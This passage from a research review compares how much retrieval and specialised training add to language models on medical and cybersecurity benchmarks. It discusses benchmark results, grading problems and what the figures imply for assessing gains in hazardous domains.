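Averaged over the five tests, MEDITRON's lead was 6.8 points both with and without retrieval. On questions written from research papers, retrieval removed about half of the lead. On exam questions, the lead grew because retrieval lowered Llama 2's scores on two of the exams and barely changed its score on the third. The models, the search and the collection were the same throughout, so the type of question alone can determine whether retrieval narrows or widens the lead.

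MEDITRON is also closer than MedGemma to a test of continued pretraining. Its paper is titled *Scaling medical pretraining for large language models*, but Xiong and colleagues describe the difference between the two models as supervised fine-tuning, so the gains may reflect a mixture of methods.

Matching the documents to the questions matters a great deal when the questions are about research findings. GPT-3.5 scored 36.0% on PubMedQA without retrieval. It scored at most 31.0% when retrieving from the textbooks, with any search method Xiong and colleagues used, and up to 69.0% when retrieving from research abstracts. *MRAG* (2026), another biomedical test of retrieval, also found a general collection much less useful than a medical one for PubMedQA.

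The choice of documents hardly mattered on MedQA. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without retrieval and between 63.5% and 67.5% with every collection and search method that Xiong and colleagues tried. One collection was Jin and colleagues' textbooks, which held the evidence for most exam questions even though a keyword search usually missed it. Buskila's choice of MedMCQA explanations therefore probably isn't the main reason retrieval failed, and textbooks might have done little better with the same kind of search.

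Better search can help with exam questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B with a single retrieved passage scored 65.0% on MedQA with a standard search, and 72.0% when the system also rewrote the query and filtered out irrelevant evidence. That seven-point improvement is larger than the remaining gain in Buskila's experiment. But better search might not shrink MedGemma's lead, because it could help MedGemma just as much.

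Model size seems to matter less. *MRAG* found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with model size in the Qwen family. But GPT-4, by far the strongest model Xiong and colleagues tested, lost 1.2 points on MedQA with retrieval, while the small models Ovadia and colleagues tested gained a lot on anatomy. A larger model is better at using a relevant passage, but that doesn't help when the search returns irrelevant ones.

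How well the base model uses retrieved passages affects how much training can add. On PubMedQA, retrieval raised Llama 2 from 42.2% to 50.4% and GPT-3.5 from 36.0% to 67.4%. MEDITRON reached only 56.4% with the same passages. Part of its remaining gain over Llama 2 may therefore have come from compensating for Llama 2's poor use of the passages, and training would add less to an open model that already uses them well.

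### When the right document exists

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check how much search success explains newer models' open-book scores. The researchers built 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients, had doctors check the questions, and placed the reports in a searchable collection of 53,617 reports. The models gave free-form answers. The researchers measured each model's accuracy without documents, with the correct report, and with the search's top-ranked report. The best search tool ranked the correct report first for 64.3% of questions.

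These measurements supply the p, u and r of the accuracy formula given earlier. For Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 44.9% without documents and 82.5% with the correct report, the formula predicts

0.643 × 82.5% + 0.357 × 44.9% = 69.1%.

The measured score was 69.2%. For all nine models tested, the prediction was within two points of the measured score. The simple formula works well when each question has one document that answers it, and a wrong document seems to do little harm on average.

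Two of the nine were medical models built on Llama 3 70B, called Med42 and OpenBioLLM. Both trailed Llama 3.3 70B in every condition.

| Model | Closed-book | Top search result | Top three results | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| Med42 70B | 42.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 37.6% | 63.1% | 47.6% | 76.1% |

Llama 3.3 was released after the model that Med42 and OpenBioLLM started from, so the gaps are not strictly remaining gains. They still reflect the choice a user faces, because by the time someone has specialised an open model, its developer may have released a better general one. Here, the newer general model was ahead even without documents.

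The older models could also take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, which is less than the length of three average reports. Their scores fell when they were given three reports instead of one, while Llama 3.3's rose slightly. A specialised model inherits such limits from its base model, so it can score lower with retrieval for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

### Training that keeps its value

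Han and colleagues' results on clinical documents show that training can add to retrieval even when a search can find the answers, so the kind of question doesn't explain everything. Their test had 400 questions about 400 documents, all of which were in the search collection. A strong search fetched 128 passages, re-ranked them with a second model, and kept the best eight. Even with this search, training added the 10.3 and 8.6 points reported earlier, about as much as MEDITRON's gains of 10.8 and 9.6 on two of the exams.

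The training method is the most obvious difference from the 2023 experiment, which used at most ten paraphrases of each passage and left the models worse at reading. The length of the clinical documents, which averaged about 12,000 tokens, may also matter. Eight retrieved passages may not cover everything a question needs, whereas training covers the whole text.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the gain from adding training to retrieval depends heavily on the task and on the quality of the training. The gain was about zero or slightly negative for plain training on encyclopaedia articles, 4.1 points for MedGemma on exam questions, and about 9 to 10 points for elaborate synthetic training on clinical documents. The last gain is large enough that an assessor can't assume search provides the full benefit of training, even for material that a search tool can reach.

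How far this carries over to hazardous biology depends on what a person needs to know. When a paper states the fact and a query in ordinary technical terms will find it, as with PubMedQA, retrieval should supply most of what training would. Diagnosing why something has gone wrong is more like a licensing exam, because the person can describe the symptoms but doesn't know the search terms that would lead to the explanation. Training kept its value better on exam questions, so a test made only of easily searched facts would probably underestimate what training adds.

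## Biomedical studies of retrieval alone and specialised training alone

Most biomedical studies test one method at a time. Some give a general model a search tool and measure the change, and others compare a medical model with the general model it came from. They don't measure the remaining gain, but together they cover many more models, questions and search tools than the crossed experiments, so they show more clearly when each method works.

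### Where MedRAG's 18% came from

Xiong and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 with MEDITRON, also built MedRAG, a toolkit of medical search tools and document collections, and MIRAGE, a benchmark that combines 7,663 questions from five tests. They reported that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%, a figure that later papers still quote. This is the relative increase for GPT-3.5, whose average score rose 10.9 percentage points, from 60.7% to 71.6%.

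Nearly nine-tenths of GPT-3.5's increase came from the two tests based on research papers. It gained 31.4 points on PubMedQA and 16.0 on BioASQ, but only 1.6 to 2.8 on each of the three exams. GPT-4 gained 31.0 points on PubMedQA but scored lower on every exam.

PubMedQA suits retrieval unusually well. For 79.6% of questions, the top search result was the abstract the question was based on. Without documents, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored below 40% on questions with three possible answers, little better than guessing, so they had a lot of room to improve.

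Llama 2 and MEDITRON each gained only 3.1 points on average, perhaps partly because the 32 retrieved passages didn't all fit in their context windows. The passages averaged about 220 tokens each, or 7,000 in total, and these two models could process only 4,096. Mixtral, an open model with room for all the passages, gained 8.1 points. MEDITRON's remaining lead over Llama 2 might therefore shrink if both models could process every passage.

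### Five open models and ten tests

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models and found much smaller benefits. They ran five general models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten tests, using four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and online conversations between patients and doctors. Each prompt included the top five results.

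Seven of the tests ask for free-text answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored these mainly by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best collection improved each model's average by 1.2 points or less. The exception was BioASQ, where PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 21.7 to 27.4 and Llama 3.1 70B from 21.9 to 29.0, although on only 80 questions. This agrees with the MIRAGE results.

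Matching wording is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct, and on MeQSum it measures almost nothing. MeQSum pairs patients' questions with experts' summaries of those questions, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions. Without retrieval, all five scored below 6. When Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) asked models for summaries in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, an earlier version of Mistral 7B scored 33.5.

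The other three tests are multiple-choice exams, where retrieval usually lowered the average score.

| Model | Without retrieval | Best collection | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

The scores with retrieval are slightly higher than those of any single search method, so they seem to come from using the best method for each exam. A user who had to pick one method in advance would do a little worse.

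Using only five passages may have put retrieval at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues found that eight or fewer passages could lower GPT-3.5's exam scores, and that scores improved as the number rose to 32. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the number, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B did best with 25 or more, but Mistral 7B got steadily worse with more than three. *MRAG* reports that retrieval improved results on all its tasks, and that the choice of collection, search method and prompt mattered a great deal.

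### Exam scores that look too high

The exam scores without retrieval are surprisingly high for these models. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* also tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same exams and reported very different results.

| Exam | Study | Without retrieval | With ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 83.8% | 83.7–84.6% |
| MedQA | *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | 67.2% | 63.6–66.0% |
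| MedMCQA | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 80.8% | 73.7–75.9% |
| MedMCQA | *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | 52.8% | 55.2–62.0% |

Two other results are odd. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the five models, scored 72.6% on MedMCQA, while GPT-4 scored 69.9% on the same test in MIRAGE. Qwen2.5 7B beat the 72-billion-parameter version on MedQA.

The grading may explain some of this. Nourbakhsh and colleagues told each model to answer as a clinical assistant and let it write up to 300 tokens, but they describe no rule for deciding which option a response had chosen. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models often gave correct answers in unexpected formats and that the grading program had to allow for negation. A loose rule could credit a response that mentions the right option only to reject it.

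Format affected some scores. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell to 10.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its responses probably contained no answer the grader accepted.

If grading inflated the scores with and without retrieval equally, the comparison between them would still hold. But retrieval lowered Llama's MedMCQA score by 5 to 7 points in one study and raised it by 2 to 9 in the other, so the reported losses on that exam are doubtful. The two studies agree more closely on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval barely changed the score or slightly lowered it.

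### Search failures and reading failures

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is how poorly models use evidence. They chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 41% to 58%. Both Qwen models scored slightly lower than they had without documents. With only 100 questions, these small losses may be due to chance, but the Qwen models clearly didn't benefit as the Llama models did. Adding 20 unrelated documents pushed all five models below their scores without retrieval.

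Poor search was at least as big a problem in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, for which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about passages and responses for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages in their top 16. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages and Llama 3.1 8B about a quarter, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

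The experts also checked whether each response covered the essential points. Llama covered 56.9% of the points supported by a passage it cited, compared with 50.5% without retrieval. For points that no passage supported, coverage fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it, so a failed search left responses less complete than no search.

Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) got even worse search results in *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*. They tested four open models on MedQuAD questions from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. On average, only 15% of the top five passages were relevant, or less than one per question. The models did better without retrieval on automatic scores and in qualitative assessments. This is good evidence against using a poor search tool, but it doesn't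 show much about what a good one would add.

Retrieval can also help in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, healthcare professionals rated answers to 100 eye-care questions. Retrieval lowered the average accuracy rating from 3.52 to 3.23 but raised the average rating for attributing claims to evidence from 1.86 to 2.48. A user who checks the sources could catch some of the errors.

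Better sources can make retrieval much more useful. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* tested Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, on neurology questions. Limiting its search to two professional neurology sites raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. A corpus gathered for training is already restricted in this way, so studies that search poor or badly matched collections probably understate how much retrieval would help whoever gathered the corpus.

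### Medical models on unfamiliar cases

Studies of specialised training have a different weakness. Medical models may have trained on questions much like those in the tests. Dorfner and colleagues therefore used recent case challenges, 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA).

| General model → medical model | NEJM, general | NEJM, medical | JAMA, general | JAMA, medical |
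|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B → Med42 | 43.5% | 56.5% | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B → OpenBioLLM | 74.6% | 74.1% | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B → OpenBioLLM | 64.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral | 46.4% | 37.2% | 52.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Meditron | 26.8% | 4.9% | 44.3% | 12.9% |

The larger medical models matched or beat their general counterparts, while the smaller ones did much worse. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of that decline. Meditron scored 4.9%, which is below chance even with ten options per question, and its output was incomprehensible until Dorfner and colleagues rearranged the prompt. They compared it with a version of Llama 2 tuned for conversation. Xiong and colleagues note that Meditron's developers released the 70-billion-parameter version without instruction tuning. If the smaller version also lacked it, the comparison mostly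 measures how well each model follows instructions.

Dorfner and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining does more damage than fine-tuning alone, though they call their evidence insufficient. Their case scores don't support the idea. OpenBioLLM 8B, which they list as only fine-tuned, lost 34 points on the NEJM cases and 39 on the JAMA cases, more than either small model with continued pretraining.

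Their results on long documents matter more to someone who has retrieval. In one test, models answered questions about fictional patient records in the prompt. OpenBioLLM 70B scored 80.2%, close to Llama 3 70B's 81.7%. But when the records didn't contain the answer, OpenBioLLM identified this only 62.9% of the time, against 91.7% for Llama 3. A model with this weakness is more likely to invent an answer after a failed search.

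*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with reading. The models checked research articles, supplied in the prompt, against reporting criteria. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM all did worse than their general counterparts, even though they had trained on similar articles.

### Newer medical models

More recent medical models usually beat their base models. Warner and colleagues compared several of these pairs on 19 tests whose answers a program can check. They ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others.

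| General model → medical model | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 → AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B → Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Several of these gains are less certain than they look. Baichuan-M2's developers also trained it to reason before answering, which its base model does not do. In another table in the same paper, AntAngelMed and its base have almost the same score, 0.489 and 0.487. MedGemma was trained on questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, which are both among the tests. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower here but clearly higher on open-ended tasks, by 0.568 to 0.516.

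*MMBU* (2026) is a benchmark for models that read medical images. Every medically adapted model it compared had improved on older benchmarks. On MMBU, OctoMed still improved, MedGemma stayed about the same, and the Lingshu models got worse, so at least some of the gains on older benchmarks don't reflect broader medical ability.

### How much the base model matters

Switching to a newer general model can raise scores more than medical training does. On the NEJM cases, Med42's training added 13 points to Llama 2 70B's score, but Llama 3 70B, a general model released the following year, scored 31 points higher than Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 8B also beat Med42, with about a ninth as many parameters.

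Newer models show the same pattern. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1 8B scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models in relative terms. Yet Qwen3 8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score of all the models tested. Warner and colleagues found that the general model Qwen3 30B narrowly beat Baichuan-M2 on tests that a program can check, but not on open-ended tasks.

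Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the base model also matters more than the search method or collection. Their exam results mostly support this, if the scores are reliable. Without retrieval, the best and worst models were 10.7 points apart, while changing the search method shifted no model's average by much more than two points.

But in the free-text results, the five models' averages without retrieval were within 1.3 points of each other, and changing the document collection changed Llama 3.1 8B's score by about as much. On BioASQ, giving that model PubMed abstracts added 5.8 points, while switching to the 70-billion-parameter version without retrieval added only 0.3. Finding a document that answers the question can therefore help much more than using a larger model.

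An assessment of a specialised model can therefore go out of date as soon as a better general model appears. An assessor with limited time would probably learn more by testing each strong new open model with good search than by continuing to test specialised versions of an old one. Assessors would still need to measure how much specialised training adds to the new model, since someone could specialise it too. The closed-book benefit may shrink as base models improve. In Warner and colleagues' results, it was 0.057 for the weakest base and slightly below zero for the strongest, but the developers used different training methods.

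General models may not improve at hazardous biology as they have at medicine. They presumably improve at medicine partly because developers train them on plenty of medical text. If a developer keeps hazardous material out of the training data, a better general model may know no more about it than its predecessor. Both retrieval and further training would then have more to add than they do in medicine.

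### Why separate gains don't add up

Adding the gains from separate studies of retrieval and specialised training can give an estimate that is far off the gain from using both, as Xiong and colleagues' results for Llama 2 and MEDITRON show. On PubMedQA, retrieval alone added 8.2 points and medical training alone added 11.2, a total of 19.4, but the two together added only 14.2. On MedMCQA, the separate gains add up to 4.6 points, but the two together added 10.1. Averaged over all five tests, the errors cancel out, and the estimated and actual gains are both 9.9 points.

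Calculating the remaining gain requires scores with search for both the base model and the specialised model. A study of retrieval alone gives the base model's score, but a study of training alone tests the specialised model without documents, so the specialised model's score with search is still missing.

Studies that test only specialised models with search leave out the base model. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested two MedGemma and two Med42 models on radiology questions. They averaged 67% without retrieval, 67% with a conventional online search, and 75% with a multi-step search, so medical training clearly hadn't made good search redundant. Measuring what the training itself added would require scores for the matching Gemma and Llama models with the same multi-step search. Buskila and *MedMeta* made this kind of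 comparison with other search tools.

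## Evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity researchers have released many specialised models and tested many search tools, but almost always in separate studies. Further training improved models at a few analytical tasks, such as classifying a vulnerability. Search helped most with facts about particular vulnerabilities, which change daily. On practical tasks, where a model has to get something to work, the largest gain came from training on the tasks themselves.

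### What continued pretraining added

The cleanest measurement of the effect of continued pretraining comes from Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, which Kassianik and colleagues made by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. They compared the two models before any instruction tuning, so continued pretraining accounts for the whole difference between them.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Change | Llama 3.1 70B |
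|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3% | 66.2% | +3.9 | 67.8% |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 | 91.8% |
| SecBench | 73.5% | 72.3% | −1.2 | 83.2% |

Training helped on both threat-intelligence tasks but not on CyberMetric or SecBench, which test security knowledge more broadly. On those two tests, the larger general model scored 7 and 11 points higher than Foundation-Sec. Suryanto and colleagues later retested both eight-billion-parameter models and found a similar gain on root cause mapping, but an average gain of only 1.5 points across nine tests. Qwen3 8B, a newer general model, averaged 80.8% on the nine tests before any tuning, compared with 76.9% for Foundation-Sec.

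Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage from Qwen3 8B, and continued pretraining alone added 3.75 points. Most of that gain came from a small part of the corpus. Less than a billion tokens of hand-selected documents added 3.64 points, while the 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text added 1.85 when used alone. The gain of up to 5.59 points often credited to RedSage was measured after instruction tuning, when it averaged 81.3% and Qwen's own tuned version averaged 75.7%.

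Four-fifths of RedSage's 3.75-point gain came from two of the nine tests. It gained 14.9 points on root cause mapping and 12.2 on judging statements about vulnerabilities, but only about one point on average on the other seven. Like Foundation-Sec, it improved greatly on a few tasks but not much on security in general.

A more intensive method has produced larger gains. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, used a general model to rewrite a small set of expert-checked documents as paraphrases, lessons, questions and explanations. They trained Qwen models on the result, then tuned them on general and security conversations. Average accuracy rose by 13.1 points for the eight-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 32-billion one. The peak learning rate was 20 times RedSage's, so RedSage's lower rate may have limited its gain. But the two projects used different sets of tests,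 and *MiST* attributes its gains to both the rewritten text and the later tuning, so the figures don't show how much more its pretraining achieved.

### Learned skills and memorised answers

Root cause mapping scores might overstate a trained model's skill, because public vulnerability records often name the weakness that the test asks for, so a model could recall the answer instead of working it out. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) checked public training sets for leaked test questions. They found roughly 75% to 92% of the root-cause questions, depending on the detection method, in one set built partly from CTIBench. The other sets contained few or none.

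A newer test reduces this problem by using recent vulnerabilities. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three tuned models: Llama's own, Foundation-Sec's ordinary version, and a version that writes out its reasoning before answering. It gives the size of the pretraining corpus as 8 billion tokens, not 5.1 billion, and doesn't explain the difference.

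| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Foundation-Sec, tuned | Foundation-Sec, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause mapping, CTIBench | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| Root cause mapping, recent records | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 60.7% | 65.0% | 69.1% |
| CyberMetric, 2,000 questions | 85.1% | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| SecBench | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

On recent records, the ordinary Foundation-Sec model kept 14.3 points of its 17.3-point lead over Llama. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from a skill that carries over to new vulnerabilities. Weerawardhena and colleagues say they relied on pretraining for security knowledge and avoided teaching new facts during tuning, so pretraining probably accounts for much of that skill.

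On recent records, the reasoning version gained another 8.8 points, roughly matching GPT-5's 70.1%. It started from the same pretrained model, so its further gains must come from later training and the extra reasoning it does before answering. Cisco trained it on about two million worked examples, just over a quarter of them about security, and then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. An assessment that stopped after continued pretraining would have missed this improvement. However, the test is Cisco's own, and outsiders can't inspect its questions.

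### Looking up recent vulnerabilities

A model can be good at classifying vulnerabilities without knowing which products a new one affects. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested Llama 3 8B on 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities, mostly from 2024, and on 103 multiple-choice questions about a catalogue of general weakness types, which changes much more slowly.

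| Condition | Recent vulnerabilities | General weakness types |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 59.2% | 85.4% |
| Basic embedding search | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| Embedding and keyword search | 62.5% | 92.2% |
| Both searches plus identifier matching | 72.7% | not tested |
| Hand-picked context | 82.8% | not tested |

The 59.2% score shows no knowledge, because without documents the model answered "false" to every statement. Basic search did no better. It often returned a record for the wrong vulnerability, because vulnerability records resemble one another and embeddings capture little about their identifiers. The best automatic system gave extra weight to any record containing the identifier in the question, and it closed more than half of the gap between the scores with no documents and with the right context.

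Matching identifiers works only when the user already has one. Someone who sees an unfamiliar fault in a program has to search by its symptoms. Borah and colleagues suggest that missing sentence breaks and similar product names also caused errors, even when the search returned useful text.

The model could already answer most questions about general weakness types, so good search added only seven points, or seven questions. For recent vulnerabilities, the right context added almost 24 points. Retrieval helps most when the facts are newer than the model's training data, as vulnerability records often are.

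In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by the middle of that month, more than twice the total for 2025. That is more than 300 new records a day. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which describes a very small Spanish-language security model, proposes retraining it every month on the latest records. At the 2026 rate, the model would be missing more than 9,000 records by the end of each month. A search index can include a new record the same day, without any risk that the model loses other knowledge.

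A model may not memorise even the records in its training data, because many vulnerabilities get little attention. Approximate recall is also of little use, because a wrong version number or identifier makes the answer wrong. Training has more lasting value for skills that apply to every new record, such as recognising the underlying weakness.

### How much good search can add

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten general models on nine threat-intelligence tasks. Four of the tasks involve linking entries in public security catalogues. On these four, the models averaged 4.5% without documents, about 65% with ordinary search, and 97% with search tailored to the task. In the tailored search, the model first restated the question in the vocabulary of the catalogue it would search.

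These tasks suit lookup especially well because the links are already public. The closed-book scores also look too low. GPT-5 scored 15% on Cheng and colleagues' version of root cause mapping but 72.8% on the CTIBench version in Yang and colleagues' tests. Different samples of vulnerabilities are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the prompt or the scoring probably contributed. The improvement from ordinary to tailored search is more reliable because both conditions used the same questions and scoring.

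Llama 3 8B improved from 55% to 89% on the linking tasks when it used tailored search instead of ordinary search. In the securities-exam study described earlier, continued pretraining helped a small model write better queries. Here, instructions alone greatly improved a small general model's search, which leaves less for specialised training to add.

Search helped much less when models had to identify attack techniques or weaknesses described in a written report. Average scores were 49% without documents, 54% with ordinary search and 58.5% with tailored search. On one of these tasks, ordinary search lowered GPT-5's score from 83% to 74% because the model included irrelevant search results in its answer. The reports use everyday language to describe what attackers did, while the catalogues use technical categories. Training might help a model match the descriptions to the categories, but Cheng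 and colleagues did not test any security-trained models.

How the documents are organised also matters. *CTIFoundry* gave general models tools that could follow official links between records and recognise different names for the same group of attackers. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.610 when searching plain files to 0.829 with these tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.470 to 0.745. The smaller model with the tools beat the larger one with plain files. The tools came with written instructions based on an analysis of earlier failures, so the improvement reflects better guidance as well as better search.

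Without such help, security documents can be harder to search than other technical material. *RAGalyst* (2025) found that most models with retrieval did worse on security than on military or bridge-engineering documents, perhaps because the search missed more of the relevant passages.

### Specialised models with the right record

One test comes close to measuring the gain that remains under oracle retrieval. *SECURE* (2024), the benchmark from which Borah and colleagues took their questions, normally gives the model the relevant vulnerability record along with each true-or-false statement. Suryanto and colleagues ran this true-or-false test on both Foundation-Sec and RedSage. They almost certainly kept the record in the prompt, because their tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9%, almost the same as Borah and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B with the right context.

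| General model → specialised model | Root cause mapping, closed-book | Statements, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Foundation-Sec, before tuning | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Foundation-Sec, after tuning | +11.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B → RedSage, before tuning | +14.9 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B → RedSage, after tuning | +22.7 | −6.1 |

The two columns measure different tasks, so supplying the document doesn't explain all of the difference between them. Still, neither specialised model beat its general counterpart after tuning when the answer was in the prompt. RedSage's 12.2-point gain before tuning probably reflects better handling of the question format. Qwen's own tuned model scored 87.4% without any of RedSage's security training, slightly above the 87.2% RedSage reached before tuning.

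When a model has the right record, specialised training can do little to improve its answers about that record. Training could still help with harder reading, such as combining several documents. Yang and colleagues included two general tests of this kind of reading. The ordinary Foundation-Sec model scored about four points below Llama on the first and about four above it on the second. The reasoning version scored 11 points above Llama on the first and matched it on the second. Security training thus had no consistent effect on reading, while training to reason may have helped.

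Strong general models already read security documents well. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 100 selected questions. When the search had found the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89%, while Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 averaged 61%. Specialised training has more room to improve the weaker models' reading, but someone choosing an open model could also start with a better general one.

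*SECURE* also tried both methods on Llama 3 8B, but never together. With retrieval, the score on the true-or-false statements fell from 82.8% to 60.5%, probably because search results replaced the right record. The 82.8% matches Borah and colleagues' result with the right record supplied, and the 60.5% is close to their result with basic search. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model would have done better with no documents.

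### Agents in security competitions

Practical security work takes more than knowing facts about vulnerabilities. In capture-the-flag competitions, players break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Researchers use these challenges to test agents, which are models that can run software, see the result and decide what to do next. Two academic studies gave these agents a searchable collection of security knowledge.

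| Study and model | Challenges | Solved without retrieval | Solved with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Shao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Shao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Shao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 200 | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Shao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 | 200 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 100, easier | 59% | 73% |
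| Ji and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 200, harder | 6.5% | 9.0% |

In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval gave five models almost no benefit on average. A more elaborate search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 22%, but a larger and more varied collection lowered it to 15.5%, below its score without retrieval. DeepSeek V3, the only open-weight model, solved so few challenges with or without retrieval that its result is weak evidence about open models in general.

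Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, found a larger effect, especially on the easier set. Their agent retrieved information both when examining the problem and when trying out a solution. Better tools helped about as much as retrieval. The agent solved 73 of the 100 easier challenges with both, and 61 without the improved tools. A stronger model, o1-preview, then solved 11 of the remaining 27.

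Ji and colleagues also found that models did well on multiple-choice questions about the techniques involved but poorly when they had to decide for themselves which knowledge applied to a situation. This may be why retrieval helped, since it supplied a relevant reminder at the right moment. The finding also suggests that storing more facts through continued pretraining would do little to help these agents, although neither study tested this.

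Training on practical tasks has produced a much larger gain. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained an open Qwen 3.5 model on records of completed security tasks whose results a program had checked. The model's score on CyberGym, a practical benchmark, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, well above the scores of two other open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, in the same set-up. This method was neither retrieval nor continued pretraining on a field's literature, so an assessor who tested only those two would have missed the gain.

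Such training can also teach some tacit knowledge. Developers can collect many successful examples of software tasks because a computer can quickly check whether each attempt worked. Laboratory work can't be checked as quickly or cheaply, so the result is weaker evidence about biology than about security.

### The missing comparison

No published security study appears to report all four scores needed to calculate the remaining gain. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model with several kinds of retrieval, but on only five queries, and left comparisons with other models for future work. Google's SecGemini combines a reasoning model with live access to threat intelligence. Kassianik and colleagues list its scores on the two CTIBench tasks as 86.3% and 86.1%, the highest in their comparison. Those scores are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the model and the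 live access each contributed.

Most of what such a study needs is already public, including Foundation-Sec, its base model and *CTIConnect*'s questions. A researcher could test both models closed-book, with ordinary search, with tailored search and with the right documents supplied. Giving both models identical instruction tuning would isolate the effect of continued pretraining. With about 1,860 questions, the study could reliably detect a difference of roughly three points.

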